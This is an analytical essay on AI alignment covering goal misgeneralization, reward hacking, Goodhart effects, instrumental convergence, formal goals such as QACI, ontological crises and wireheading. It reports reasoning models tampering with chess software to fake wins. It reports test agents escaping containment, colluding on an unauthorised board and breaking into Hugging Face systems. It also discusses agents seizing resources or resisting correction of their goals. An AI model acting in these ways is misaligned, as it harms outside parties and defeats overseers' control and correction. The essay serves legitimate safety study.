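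In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found similar behaviour in more kinds of system. In one game, monsters chased an agent that could collect apples for points and shields for protection. An agent trained on games of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on games of 100 steps behaved correctly. In a three-dimensional world, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres by following an expert. When a new partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, though it could observe every penalty.

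Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, showed the same pattern without any reinforcement learning. The researchers gave it ten examples of arithmetic dialogues, each with two unknown quantities to ask about. When they then asked for 6 + 2, it replied with a question about the value of 6.

Shah and colleagues worry most about a hypothetical case. A capable system with the wrong goal might know that its developers would shut it down for misbehaving, and so act exactly like a well-behaved system throughout training. No score based on behaviour could distinguish the two. They acknowledge that their real examples are weak evidence of how common the failure is, because they designed many of them to fail, and that the theory does not predict which of the possible goals training will produce.

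### Bad rewards and badly learned ones

One of the examples from Shah and colleagues may not belong with the others. InstructGPT, a language model trained from human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It might have learned to always be informative because it was trained only on harmless questions. But its developers had told the raters to put helpfulness first, so the raters might have approved of the answer. If so, the model learned its reward correctly, and the flaw was in the reward itself.

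One example of a faulty reward comes from a boat-racing game. Developers wanted the agent they were training to finish the race, but the game gave points for checkpoints along the course, and the agent learned to circle endlessly, collecting points.

| | Boat race | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| What the developers wanted | Finish the race | Get the coin |
| What earned reward | Checkpoints | The coin |
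| What the agent did | Circled through checkpoints | Ran to the end of the level |
| Reward it earned | High | Low when the coin moved |

Langosco and colleagues use the bottom row to tell the two failures apart. An agent that exploits a badly written reward (reward hacking) scores well by that reward, while an agent that learns the wrong goal from a correct reward scores badly by it. The remedies also differ. Moving the coin around in training helps the CoinRun agent, but more varied racecourses would only give the boat more practice at finding circles that score points. A perfect formula would prevent the boat's failure but not the CoinRun agent's. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that both failures can occur in one system, which might learn the wrong goal from a reward that was already wrong.

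Trained models can also do something like reward hacking when they follow written instructions. Researchers told reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 to beat a strong chess program, and the models often tampered with the game's software to register a win once they judged that they couldn't win legally.

Such an attempt can meet a test's written criterion, in this case a registered win, without doing the task. The test measures how well the model does the task, rather than how well it meets the criterion, only if such attempts count as failures. The chess games show how finished models behave, but not whether a faulty reward in training taught them to cheat.

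Greater ability can make either failure worse. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) notes that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps between a reward and the intended task. It proposes testing models on measures of the task that were not used in training, much as researchers already test them on unseen examples. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a sound model of the world but a biased model of the reward. Improving its model of the world would make it better at reaching the wrong goal.

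### How much variety is enough

Moving 2% of the coins nearly cures the CoinRun agent of goal misgeneralization, but a little variety is not always enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies when it works. In the paper, a level is "distinguishing" if an agent pursuing the wrong goal can lose reward there. Suppose one training level in 1,000 is distinguishing and the best possible score on each level is 1. An agent with the wrong goal then loses at most 0.001 on average. If training stops within 0.01 of the best average score, it may produce this agent, which could fail almost everywhere in a world full of distinguishing levels.

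They proved that training avoids this if it minimizes the largest expected regret that an adversary could cause by choosing the levels, instead of maximizing the average score. Regret is the gap between an agent's score on a level and the best possible score there. If the agent had the wrong goal, the adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, where the agent's losses are easy to see.

In the experiments, a mouse searched small mazes for cheese or opened chests with keys. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal in two of the three games until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal, while 1% was enough in the third. Training against an adversary usually needed far fewer of these levels. The best version worked in every game even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score for each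 level. One version that estimated this score did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game, because the estimates misdirected the adversary.

The method also assumes that trainers can create the rare distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. Both assumptions are reasonable in a game with a mouse and cheese. With QACI, the trainers would need cases in which following the formula and merely pleasing the operators lead to different actions. They would also have to know which action scores higher under the formula, which they can't know if nobody can compute it.

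Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether researchers could at least predict which goal an agent will learn. They trained agents to fetch one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained many of them to fetch another. They then offered each agent every pair from a set of 24 objects, most of which it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first. Although training did not require consistent preferences, a single score for each object, based on some of an agent's choices, predicted which object the agent reached first more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

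The agents' preferences also depended on their training history. Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour did, and a preference learned in the first stage of training tended to persist after the second, even when the second goal was unrelated to it. Brown and Young built a model with 57 parameters that predicted the preferences of all 298 agents from their training alone. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages well.

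These results weaken the view that training might produce practically any goal, but they don't show that it produces the intended one. If early preferences persist in larger systems, a network trained first on human writing and then on a formula might keep goals from that writing. The evidence comes from one type of network in one type of maze, with a single training run for each agent. Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred the yellow gem because it followed colour over shape, so even this simple regularity may depend on the details.

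### The Objective Satisfaction Assumption

More data, larger networks and longer training all reduce the gap between a written objective and the trained result. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the gap never closes. They use the name "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" for the common belief that a trained model actually satisfies its objective. To show why it fails, they divide the model's shortfall into three errors:

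- Approximation error arises because no network of the chosen size and design can represent the ideal behaviour exactly.
- Estimation error arises because developers train on a limited sample of situations that differs from the world.
- Optimization error arises because the training algorithm stops before it finds the best parameters.

Suppose ideal behaviour has a real-world loss of 0, with lower losses being better. The best network of the chosen size has a loss of 0.02, the one that best fits the training sample has 0.05, and the one that training actually finds has 0.06. The successive gaps are the approximation error (0.02), the estimation error (0.03) and the optimization error (0.01). The CoinRun agent failed mainly because of estimation error, since its sample of levels left out the cases that mattered.

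Maier and colleagues conclude that real models almost never satisfy their objectives. They argue that none of the errors can be negative, so the assumption holds only if all of them are zero. This isn't quite right, because optimization error can offset some of the estimation error. For example, stopping training early sometimes gives a network that does better in the real world than the one that fits the sample best. But the errors are very unlikely to cancel exactly, so the conclusion still holds.

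They add that nobody can write a formula for what developers want. Supporters of formal goals disagree, but the three errors would arise even with a perfect formula.

The rest of the argument concerns what happens when a system optimizes hard for something slightly wrong. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose a machine scores plans whose real values are spread evenly between 0 and 10. It scores 999 plans in 1,000 correctly and gives the other one a score of 100, whatever it is worth. If the machine picks the best-scoring of 10 plans, its choice is worth about 9 on average. If it picks from 10,000, it will almost certainly choose a plan with the false score of 100, which will be worth about 5 on average, no better than a random pick. If the wrongly scored plans were all disasters, the larger search would almost certainly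 pick one.

Maier and colleagues rely on mathematical work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, which compares how often the error and the true value take extreme values. If extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, harder optimization keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common, optimization first stops helping and then does harm, in some cases without limit. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences are complicated and errors can grow in any respect that the objective leaves out. Because nobody can find the breaking point in advance, and a system that escapes control may do so irreversibly, they call for limiting how far developers optimize such systems. Developers could stop training early to leave a safety margin, or restrict the size of models.

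### Errors that can matter and errors that must

The three errors mean that a trained model will fall short of its objective, but this need not hurt anyone if the error is small everywhere. Suppose the plan-scoring machine was wrong about every plan, but never by more than 1 point. However many plans it searched, its choice would be worth at most 2 points less than the best one available. An error that is small only on average can be ruinous, because a strong optimizer seeks out the rare large errors, like the thin spike that Cross and colleagues added to a value function.

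Training gives developers evidence about average errors but much less about the largest one. This gap is a reason for caution, but it does not show that extreme errors are large or that the harmful case is the usual one. The mathematical results hold for particular families of probability distributions, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody knows which family describes a real AI system.

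Other work on imperfect rewards draws similar distinctions. Researchers call a substitute reward "hackable" if it ever ranks a worse policy above a better one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a reward is hackable is not enough to tell whether the agent will end up with a good, bad or catastrophic policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies imperfect rewards for language models and, as its title suggests, considers that some errors may help.

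A formal goal is more vulnerable than most objectives to small errors in what the system learns to pursue. A chatbot that answers slightly imperfectly is still useful, and its developers can correct it. Orthogonal's plan calls for a machine that finds the highest-scoring action among all those open to it and takes that action once. That kind of search is the most likely to find a case where the goal the machine pursues differs from the goal as written.

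### Counting goals

Some critics reject the argument from the number of possible goals because the same reasoning wrongly implies that image classifiers can't work. Far more functions fit a set of labelled photographs and mislabel every new one than fit the set and label new ones correctly. Classifiers work because training strongly favours some of these functions over others. Counting the possible goals therefore can't predict which one a system will have unless one also knows how likely training is to produce each of them.

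The experiments partly support this reply. The CoinRun agent learned to go right, which is simple and closely tied to winning, rather than an arbitrary goal from the enormous number that fitted its training. Shah and colleagues likewise say that a network's built-in tendencies will usually make one outcome much more likely than another. But those tendencies can favour the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback. A formula with QACI's layers of universes and counterfactuals is neither simple nor a source of frequent feedback. So the critics are right that counting alone can't show that training will fail, but this gives little reason to expect a system to learn a formal goal.

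### Building the goal in

Orthogonal replies that it never meant to train a network on its formula, because it wants a new kind of agent that takes its goal as an input. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a partial version of this idea, in which programmers write the search procedure themselves and train a separate model only to predict the written objective. Training would then reward accurate predictions, even where an inaccurate one would happen to lead to good behaviour. This removes some of the ways a system could acquire a wrong goal, but the model's predictions can still be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

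A formula improves on this design because the machine would have the objective itself rather than a learned imitation of it. But the machine would still need to estimate the formula's value. If engineers trained a component to do that, they would have to use formulas whose values they could check, then trust the component with one whose value depends on a week that never happened. Its accuracy there would again depend on how training generalizes, and no later observation would expose a mistake. Engineers could avoid training by designing the estimator by hand, but nobody has a practical design.

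In *The Plan*, John Wentworth (2025) proposes letting training produce a capable system and changing its goal afterwards. Engineers would learn to read the AI's internal concepts, choose one that would make a good target, and redirect the AI's search towards it. This requires the AI to contain both a search process that engineers can point at different targets and a concept worth pointing it at. If this worked, the goal that training had produced would not matter.

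The approach also depends on concepts that people and machines share. Most of Wentworth's research is about "natural abstractions", summaries that suit some part of the world so well that very different minds should arrive at them. His standard example is a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules quickly magnify any uncertainty about their positions and speeds, so after a short time the only facts useful for predicting the gas are its energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. That would be as true for an alien or a superintelligence as for a person. Leake avoids pointing to concepts inside an AI because they may disappear as the AI revises its picture of the world, but a natural abstraction should survive because every good picture would contain it.

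By the end of 2025, Wentworth and his colleagues had mathematical results about what information such a summary must carry. They did not yet know how networks represent that information internally, and called this part of the work wide open. One commenter doubted the method would reach the concepts that matter most, because love and humour may be natural for human minds but not for an AI built differently, and people's values may develop as they do because of how human brains work. If so, engineers would have to aim the search at an indirect definition of what people would want after reflection, such as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. The commenter did not expect an AI to form that concept without being taught it, and couldn't see how anyone would point the search at it even if the AI had it.

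## Why a mathematical goal leads to action in the outside world

Even if engineers could make a machine pursue a formula exactly as written, the formula would define only success, and the machine would still choose how to achieve it. This matters even when the goal has nothing to do with the physical world. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, usually gets credit for pointing out that a machine asked to prove a hard theorem might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made the same point with a machine whose goal is to calculate as many digits of π as possible.

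Computing power is an instrumental goal, something an agent seeks because it helps with almost any other goal. Bostrom's list also includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and resources in general. He uses the term instrumental convergence for the idea that very different agents would seek the same things. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* compares it to landing on a distant planet and finding huge metal pipes and high-voltage cables. A visitor couldn't tell whether the builders were making cars or computers, but would still guess that someone had built the structure for a purpose.

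### What it would take to stay put

A machine might have a utility of 1 if it proves its theorem and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose it has a 0.60 chance of success on its own computer and a 0.99 chance with far more computing power. Its expected utility equals its chance of success, so having the extra power raises it by 0.39. The machine will keep to its own computer only if the act of taking that power would lower its expected utility by more than 0.39.

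The formula has no term for the people who own the other computers, so the only possible drawback is a lower chance of a proof. If a failed attempt means that someone switches the machine off, not trying is better whenever the attempt has less than about a 61% chance of working, because 0.61 × 0.99 is about 0.60. If a failed attempt leaves the machine where it was, trying is worthwhile even if it is unlikely to work. The machine might also try the theorem on its own computer first and look for more power only if that fails, which would happen four times in ten, or every time with a theorem it could never prove alone.

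Computing the digits of π gives a stronger incentive, because the machine never finishes. If it has 100 days and spends the first 10 multiplying its computing power by a hundred, it ends up with 90 times as many digits as if it had started computing them right away. If it has only 10 days, the same plan leaves it with no digits, so a short deadline can make it better to use the computing power it already has.

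Giving a goal a definite end doesn't entirely remove the incentive to act in the outside world. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (Salib and Goldstein, 2025) retells Bostrom's story of a machine that has to make exactly one million paperclips. The machine makes them but can never be completely sure it counted correctly, so it turns the solar system into equipment for checking. Raising its confidence from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds only 0.0009 to its expected utility, but it values nothing else.

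### A machine trained only on mathematics

Minsky's argument applies only to a machine that knows about the world, has some way to affect it, and has a goal that puts no limits on how the machine pursues it. A system might have none of these if it is trained only to take statements in a formal language and return proofs for another program to check.

A system trained only on mathematics has no notion of data centres or people, so it can't plan to use them. But it might still pick up some information about the outside world. The time a calculation takes depends on the hardware, and the choice of theorems reflects what people find interesting or useful. The system would learn a good deal more from questions about unsolved problems in physics. It is hard to say how much a very capable system could work out from such traces.

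A system that knew nothing about the outside world could still go wrong by finding a bug in the proof checker and returning false proofs that pass. This probably wouldn't be dangerous. A system that also knew about its operators might try to get them to ask easier questions.

A system that can only return proofs has little power of its own, but people may act on what it returns. They might use its results to break encryption or design weapons, or rely on proofs too long for anyone to check. These dangers would exist even if the system had no goals. Accepting only proofs that someone can check independently would help with errors but not with misuse.

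Whether the system has an unlimited goal depends on how it works. A program that checks every possible proof in order of length until it finds a valid one never compares actions in the world, even on a faster computer. The argument applies to a machine that chooses actions by how much they raise the chance of finding a proof. Training might produce such a machine by accident, since the goals a network learns can extend beyond its training tasks.

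A narrow theorem prover could be fairly safe, but Orthogonal's machine can't be narrow, because it has to know a lot about people and the world to estimate the user's answer. Its output also has to make a large difference, or there would be little reason to build it.

### Useful things and things worth pursuing

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), questions the inference that an agent will pursue whatever would be useful to it. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but most people don't try to become one, because it would take too much time and probably fail. In the theorem example, the gain of 0.39 shows that computing power is useful, but concluding that the machine would try to get it requires a further assumption about what the machine would have to give up or risk.

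Some people reply that these costs would be small for a superintelligent machine. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the machine's desires. Bostrom's argument is supposed to work without any such assumption.

Gallow investigates what follows from rationality alone by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. Each possible outcome gets a random value, with the same average for all outcomes. Two outcomes count as different if Sia acted differently in them, so Sia might calculate digits of π and prefer not to take a break to gather resources. If two actions have different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With more than two actions, some can be more likely to be chosen than others, but each of *n* actions has at least a 1 in 2^(n−1) chance, which is 25% for three actions.

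Gallow does find some biases. Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. If an action is equally likely to lead to any of four outcomes, its expected utility is an average of four random values, so it varies only half as much as the utility of an action that certainly leads to one outcome. The certain action is therefore more often the best of several options, and also more often the worst.

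Sia also tends to choose actions that allow more choices later. Suppose it is offered one prize a day for ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize is the best only one time in ten, so Sia waits 90% of the time. This looks like a preference for power, but it can lead Sia to risk its own existence. If Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and choose again if it survives, the bias favours roulette.

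The remaining bias is towards the AI keeping its present desires, which Gallow finds the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking, and adds that a more likely choice may still be unlikely. For example, someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues separately that such arguments depend on what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the leading accounts don't support the dangerous conclusion.

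Gallow's results are a good argument against expecting an agent to seize resources when we know nothing about its goal. They are much less reassuring when someone has written the goal down. A formula that gives 1 to every world containing the proof is nothing like a random draw, because its value depends only on whether the proof exists, not on how the machine got it or on anything else. The comparison of 0.60 with 0.99 still holds for that formula. Its author could add a penalty for taking other people's computers, but would then face the coffee problem again, because "taking" and "other people's" would have to be defined in mathematics.

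### Acting on guesses about the goal

A machine that pursued QACI would have to choose its first actions before it knew which actions would serve its goal. It could use more computing power to work out the goal as well as to achieve it. Leake once explained an early version of the scheme with a story in which an AI does this and things go well. To improve its guesses about the user's eventual answer, the AI scans her brain, breaks into computers across the internet and takes over the world. It may also turn large uninhabited areas into computing equipment.

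Leake claims only eventual alignment for the scheme, so the AI may act badly until it is capable enough. Continuous alignment would mean acting well at every stage. Leake prefers a goal that is right from some point onwards to one that is right only up to some point, because an AI may suddenly become capable enough to defeat whatever kept a weaker version under control. To get the AI safely through the early stages, Leake suggests controlling the order in which it gains abilities, and hopes there may be ways to check its guesses before releasing it.

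The main hope is that uncertainty will make the AI careful, without anyone having to program caution into it separately. The AI doesn't know what the user will finally ask for, but it can guess that she would strongly dislike widespread damage, so it should avoid causing any.

How well this works depends on the numbers. Suppose the machine from the theorem example has a goal it can't yet evaluate. Seizing computing power is worth 0.99, as before, if the true goal allows it, and 0 if the true goal forbids it. Not seizing it is worth 0.60 either way.

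| Chance, in the AI's view, that its goal forbids seizing power | Value of seizing | Value of staying put |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The AI holds back only if it assigns at least about a 39% chance to its goal forbidding the seizure. An AI that understood people well would easily pass that threshold, but one that learned about computers before people might not. A goal that is very hard to work out raises the threshold. If the AI had only a 0.05 chance of succeeding on its own machine, it would seize the power even if it was 90% sure that this was forbidden, because the remaining 0.10 chance that it was allowed is still more than 0.05.

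A goal that ranked a forbidden seizure far below ordinary failure would make the AI more cautious. If a forbidden seizure were worth −10 instead of 0, a 4% chance that the seizure was forbidden would be enough to stop the machine with the 0.60 chance from attempting it. But the AI would have to guess how bad the seizure was, as well as whether it was forbidden.

One critic asked Leake why anyone should expect the AI to be careful enough. He thought anyone who could get an AI through this stage safely would probably have solved alignment already, because most of the problem is getting an AI to do anything at all without destroying the world, not writing down the one true utility function. Leake replied that the AI would be careful because it was ultimately aligned, and its best guess about its goal would include not destroying everything that matters. The critic answered that humans want there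 to be more humans, and still came close to a nuclear war. Another participant reasonably objected that people don't have that goal, but the critic's main point doesn't depend on the example. An AI may already be powerful while its best guess is still wrong, and behaving well later wouldn't undo the damage.

The hope that the AI will be careful also fits the earlier version of QACI better than the present one. In the story, the AI's goal is a utility function over worlds, so damage done along the way would lower the utility. The present formula scores only the AI's final output, so avoiding damage during the search depends on containment.

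The opposite worry is that the AI might do nothing forever. A participant who had come to think the scheme workable after long discussions with Leake expected the AI to be extremely cautious, because everything it values depends on a question it can't yet answer, and it might never be sure of doing any good. But an expected-utility maximiser doesn't need to be sure. It compares doing nothing with its other options, and a slight difference between two guesses is enough to decide which it chooses. If an AI did nothing because its guesses were evenly matched, a small piece of new evidence could make it start acting, so its inaction would be poor evidence that it was safe.

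### The Hugging Face incident

In May 2025, Salib and Goldstein argued that language models had weakened the older fears, because these models had become excellent reasoners mostly by imitating people and didn't seem to be maximisers. But newer models were also trained on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Salib and Goldstein warned that this training might push them towards the strange behaviour that the older arguments had predicted.

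In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a particular program through a particular flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research network. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

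Many of these agents had tasks they couldn't do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents were like the machine that could never prove its theorem alone, for which any chance of success through the outside world is better than none. The other conditions of Minsky's argument held too. The agents knew a lot about computers, and they could get out through a service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. Some eventually stopped thinking about their own tasks and gathered access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group.

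Most of the agents already had the right flag, which they could work out without breaking into anything. But they had read that the test also checked how an agent got the flag, and they believed they would fail that check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

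The incident is strong evidence that a bounded goal can lead an agent to act against outside systems. The agent's task had a definite end and a score, though the test had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. The incident also counts against any plan that relies on containment, as QACI does.

It is much weaker evidence about machines that maximise a formula, because these agents didn't behave much like maximisers. METR found that some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances so that the others would get information. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined partly from a general tendency to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined. But OpenAI quotes agents that refused because they thought the attack was wrong. An agent that cared only about its own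 score would have had no reason to risk it for others or to refuse on ethical grounds.

Habits from training may explain part of what happened. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced it. In later tests, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. METR didn't study how the behaviour arose in training. Its investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

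The agents didn't know how the test would calculate their scores, and they attacked another company's systems because they guessed wrong. This mistake is closer to the problem with formal goals, because a machine pursuing QACI would also have to guess its score.

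## Keeping the goal intact as the agent learns and changes itself

A machine's estimates of its score should improve as it learns, but learning also changes the machine. It may start to describe the world in new terms, alter the hardware that stores its goal, or build a better machine to take over its work. Even if the original system pursued its formula faithfully, later versions might pursue something else.

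A chess program has none of these problems because its world is a board, and no legal move can change its code or what counts as checkmate. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such agents "dualistic" because they stand outside the world they act on. Their example is Alexei, a video game player who sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, is also dualistic. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but AIXI itself is not computable, so it can't appear in any of them and can't represent an anvil falling on its own computer.

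Emmy, a robot, is part of the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world, so her picture of it leaves things out and will need revising. She is also made of the same stuff as everything around her, so her actions can affect her own memory and she can rebuild herself. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent embedded. One reader of their essay pointed out that an agent outside its world could also discover that its goal used the wrong concepts, which is true if the agent has a single mistaken model. But an outside agent like Alexei could at least start with a utility function for every possible world, which Emmy is too small to store.

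### A goal about atoms

Suppose engineers want a machine to make diamonds. They give it a model of the world in terms of atoms, and a utility function that counts carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Later the machine finds that a quantum model predicts its observations better. Atoms are not basic objects in the new model and may not appear in it at all, so the utility function no longer assigns a value to any state in the machine's model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. The machine can't plan until something resolves the crisis, and the original goal doesn't specify how to do that.

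A goal that referred only to the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, would avoid the crisis, because the inputs stay the same however the agent's model of physics changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because the people who build the agent care about what it does to the world, and the reward signal is only a stand-in that the agent may try to manipulate.

His own method translates the goal from the old model into the new one. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. At every step the agent acts, the model moves to another state with some probability, and the agent makes an observation that depends on the new state. A map, φ, gives the probability that a state of the new model corresponds to each state of the old one. The utility of a new state is then an average of old utilities:

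U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t), summed over all states *t* of the old model

To find φ, a program also looks for a map in the opposite direction and tries to make each model imitate the other. It translates a state of the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. The program runs the same test in reverse, and also compares what the two models predict the agent will observe. It calculates each mismatch as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and adjusts the maps in small steps to reduce the total.

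The test case was an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten runs gave this map:

| Square in the new model | Corresponding square in the old model | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
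| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The ends are easy to match because the agent sees the same thing there in both models. But suppose its goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares. The map would give a utility of 1 to the fourth square of the longer corridor and about 0.5 to the third. That is right if the engineers wanted the agent next to the last square, but wrong if they wanted it two steps from the left-hand end. The program can't work out which they meant from the structure of the two models.

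De Blanc points out that the method also has more basic limits. It is ad hoc, covers only finite models, and needs too much computation for large ones. Even in the corridor, different starting points led the program to different solutions. The programmers must also understand the original model well enough to attach utilities to it, and they may not if the machine learned that model from experience. Nobody could use the method to translate a goal defined in terms of atoms into one defined in terms of quantum physics.

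People have been through such changes without losing their goals. A jeweller who studies quantum mechanics, for example, still wants the same stones. Demski and Garrabrant suggest this is because everything people value seems to belong to high-level descriptions of the world, such as those that mention tables and chairs, so a revolution in physics need not affect it. This favours goals that use ordinary concepts, although Demski and Garrabrant don't know what would happen to values if the high-level description itself changed radically.

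### What stays fixed in a formula

Orthogonal's solution is to leave physical concepts out of the goal, so that there is nothing to translate. If a machine pursuing QACI revises its physics, it will revise its beliefs about where the user's file is, but the definition of the score will stay the same. This improves on the diamond goal because a fully defined formula always has a right answer, even if the machine can't find it. After the crisis, there is no right answer about what counts as a diamond, because nobody decided what the word should mean in a world without atoms.

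One critic of Leake's plan denied that mathematics offers this security. The critic argued that any part of a system's ontology can drift, even the foundations of mathematics, which people still disagree about. The critic concluded that alignment has to be a continuing process and can't rest on a single clever principle.

The point about foundations is weak, because philosophers who dispute what numbers are can still agree on what a given program will print after a thousand steps. Some might deny that a sum over infinitely many programs has a definite value, but this is a remote worry. The critic has a stronger case about the link between the formula and the world. No machine can compute the QACI score, so any machine will have to act on working beliefs, such as "the user is the woman in these recordings" or "she would disapprove of this". Such beliefs use ordinary concepts and can break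 down just as the count of carbon atoms did. The formula determines which replacement belief would be correct, but the machine can't check, because the user never lived through the week in question. So the goal may stay fixed while the machine's understanding of it drifts, and the people affected might not notice.

This kind of drift could happen even if the machine knew all of physics. Demski and Garrabrant note that a small agent might know the exact laws and starting conditions of its universe and still work out only roughly what follows from them. The agent could give mathematical claims probabilities and update them with each new proof, but its beliefs can then swing wildly instead of settling down. Logical induction, which Leake has suggested for estimating the score, was an early attempt to do better.

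A formula also contains its own assumption about the world. QACI includes only universes that a computer could simulate. If physics turned out not to be computable, every universe in the sum would at best approximate ours.

### Rewiring the counter

Even a goal that survives every change in the agent's understanding of physics has to be stored and calculated somewhere, and an embedded agent can reach that place. Suppose a machine's reward is the reading on a counter, which goes up whenever a camera sees a new diamond. The machine can raise the reading by making diamonds or by rewiring the counter.

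| Action | Diamonds made | Reading on the counter | Score for a reward-maximiser | Score for an agent that values diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make diamonds | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rewire the counter | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The reward-maximiser rewires its reward counter, a failure known as wireheading. Its builders might replace the counter with a device that works out what people would want to reward and punishes any attempt to interfere with the device. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the machine would still have an incentive to take control of the device, so the defence fails once the machine is capable enough.

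The other agent predicts what the world will contain after each action and evaluates that prediction with its current utility function. Rewiring the counter makes no diamonds, so it scores nothing. Demski and Garrabrant credit this kind of design to Daniel Dewey, and find it striking that one change in how the agent evaluates its plans solves a problem that so many patches fail to fix. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) develops a version for agents that have to learn their model of the world. It defines utility in terms of the agent's actions as well as its observations, since the model depends on both. Such an agent can tell that the reading rose because of its own rewiring.

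The cure for wireheading works only if the utility function refers to the right part of the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a utility function over states of the world that still favours self-delusion. The counter is part of the world, so "the counter reads 1,000" describes a state of the world just as "there are ten diamonds" does. Hibbard accepts that his definitions have to rest on some assumptions about the environment. The cure also brings back the ontology problem, because a model that a machine has learned for itself has no part labelled "diamond". If the programmers' way of recognising diamonds in the model also picks out glass, the machine may make glass.

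An agent that learns its utility function can also cheat without touching any signal, by shifting the evidence towards a goal that is easier to satisfy. If it is unsure whether its owners want diamonds or pebbles and will ask them, it does best by persuading them to say pebbles. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a drug that makes people want only the drug. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values people have at another, so that an AI would gain nothing by changing people to suit the outcome. PreDCA and QACI similarly base the goal on the past.

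The machine may also change its own code, deliberately or by accident. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe this with a rule for how the policy π changes from one step to the next:

π(t + 1) = C(π(t)), where *C* depends on the state of the world and the action at time *t*

Some agents allow for changes to themselves when they predict the future, while others assume they will always follow their present policy. Suppose a machine makes 10 diamonds a day. A software update would let it make 12 today but would erase its goal overnight, so it would make none tomorrow. An agent that ignores changes to itself expects 12 + 10 = 22 diamonds over the two days with the update and 20 without it, so it installs the update. An agent that allows for those changes expects only 12 with the update, so it refuses.

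Anything that keeps an agent's goal intact will also protect a wrong goal. If the second agent's developers found a mistake in its goal and came to correct it, the agent would make the same calculation. The correction is a loss under its current utility function, so it has a reason to stop the developers.

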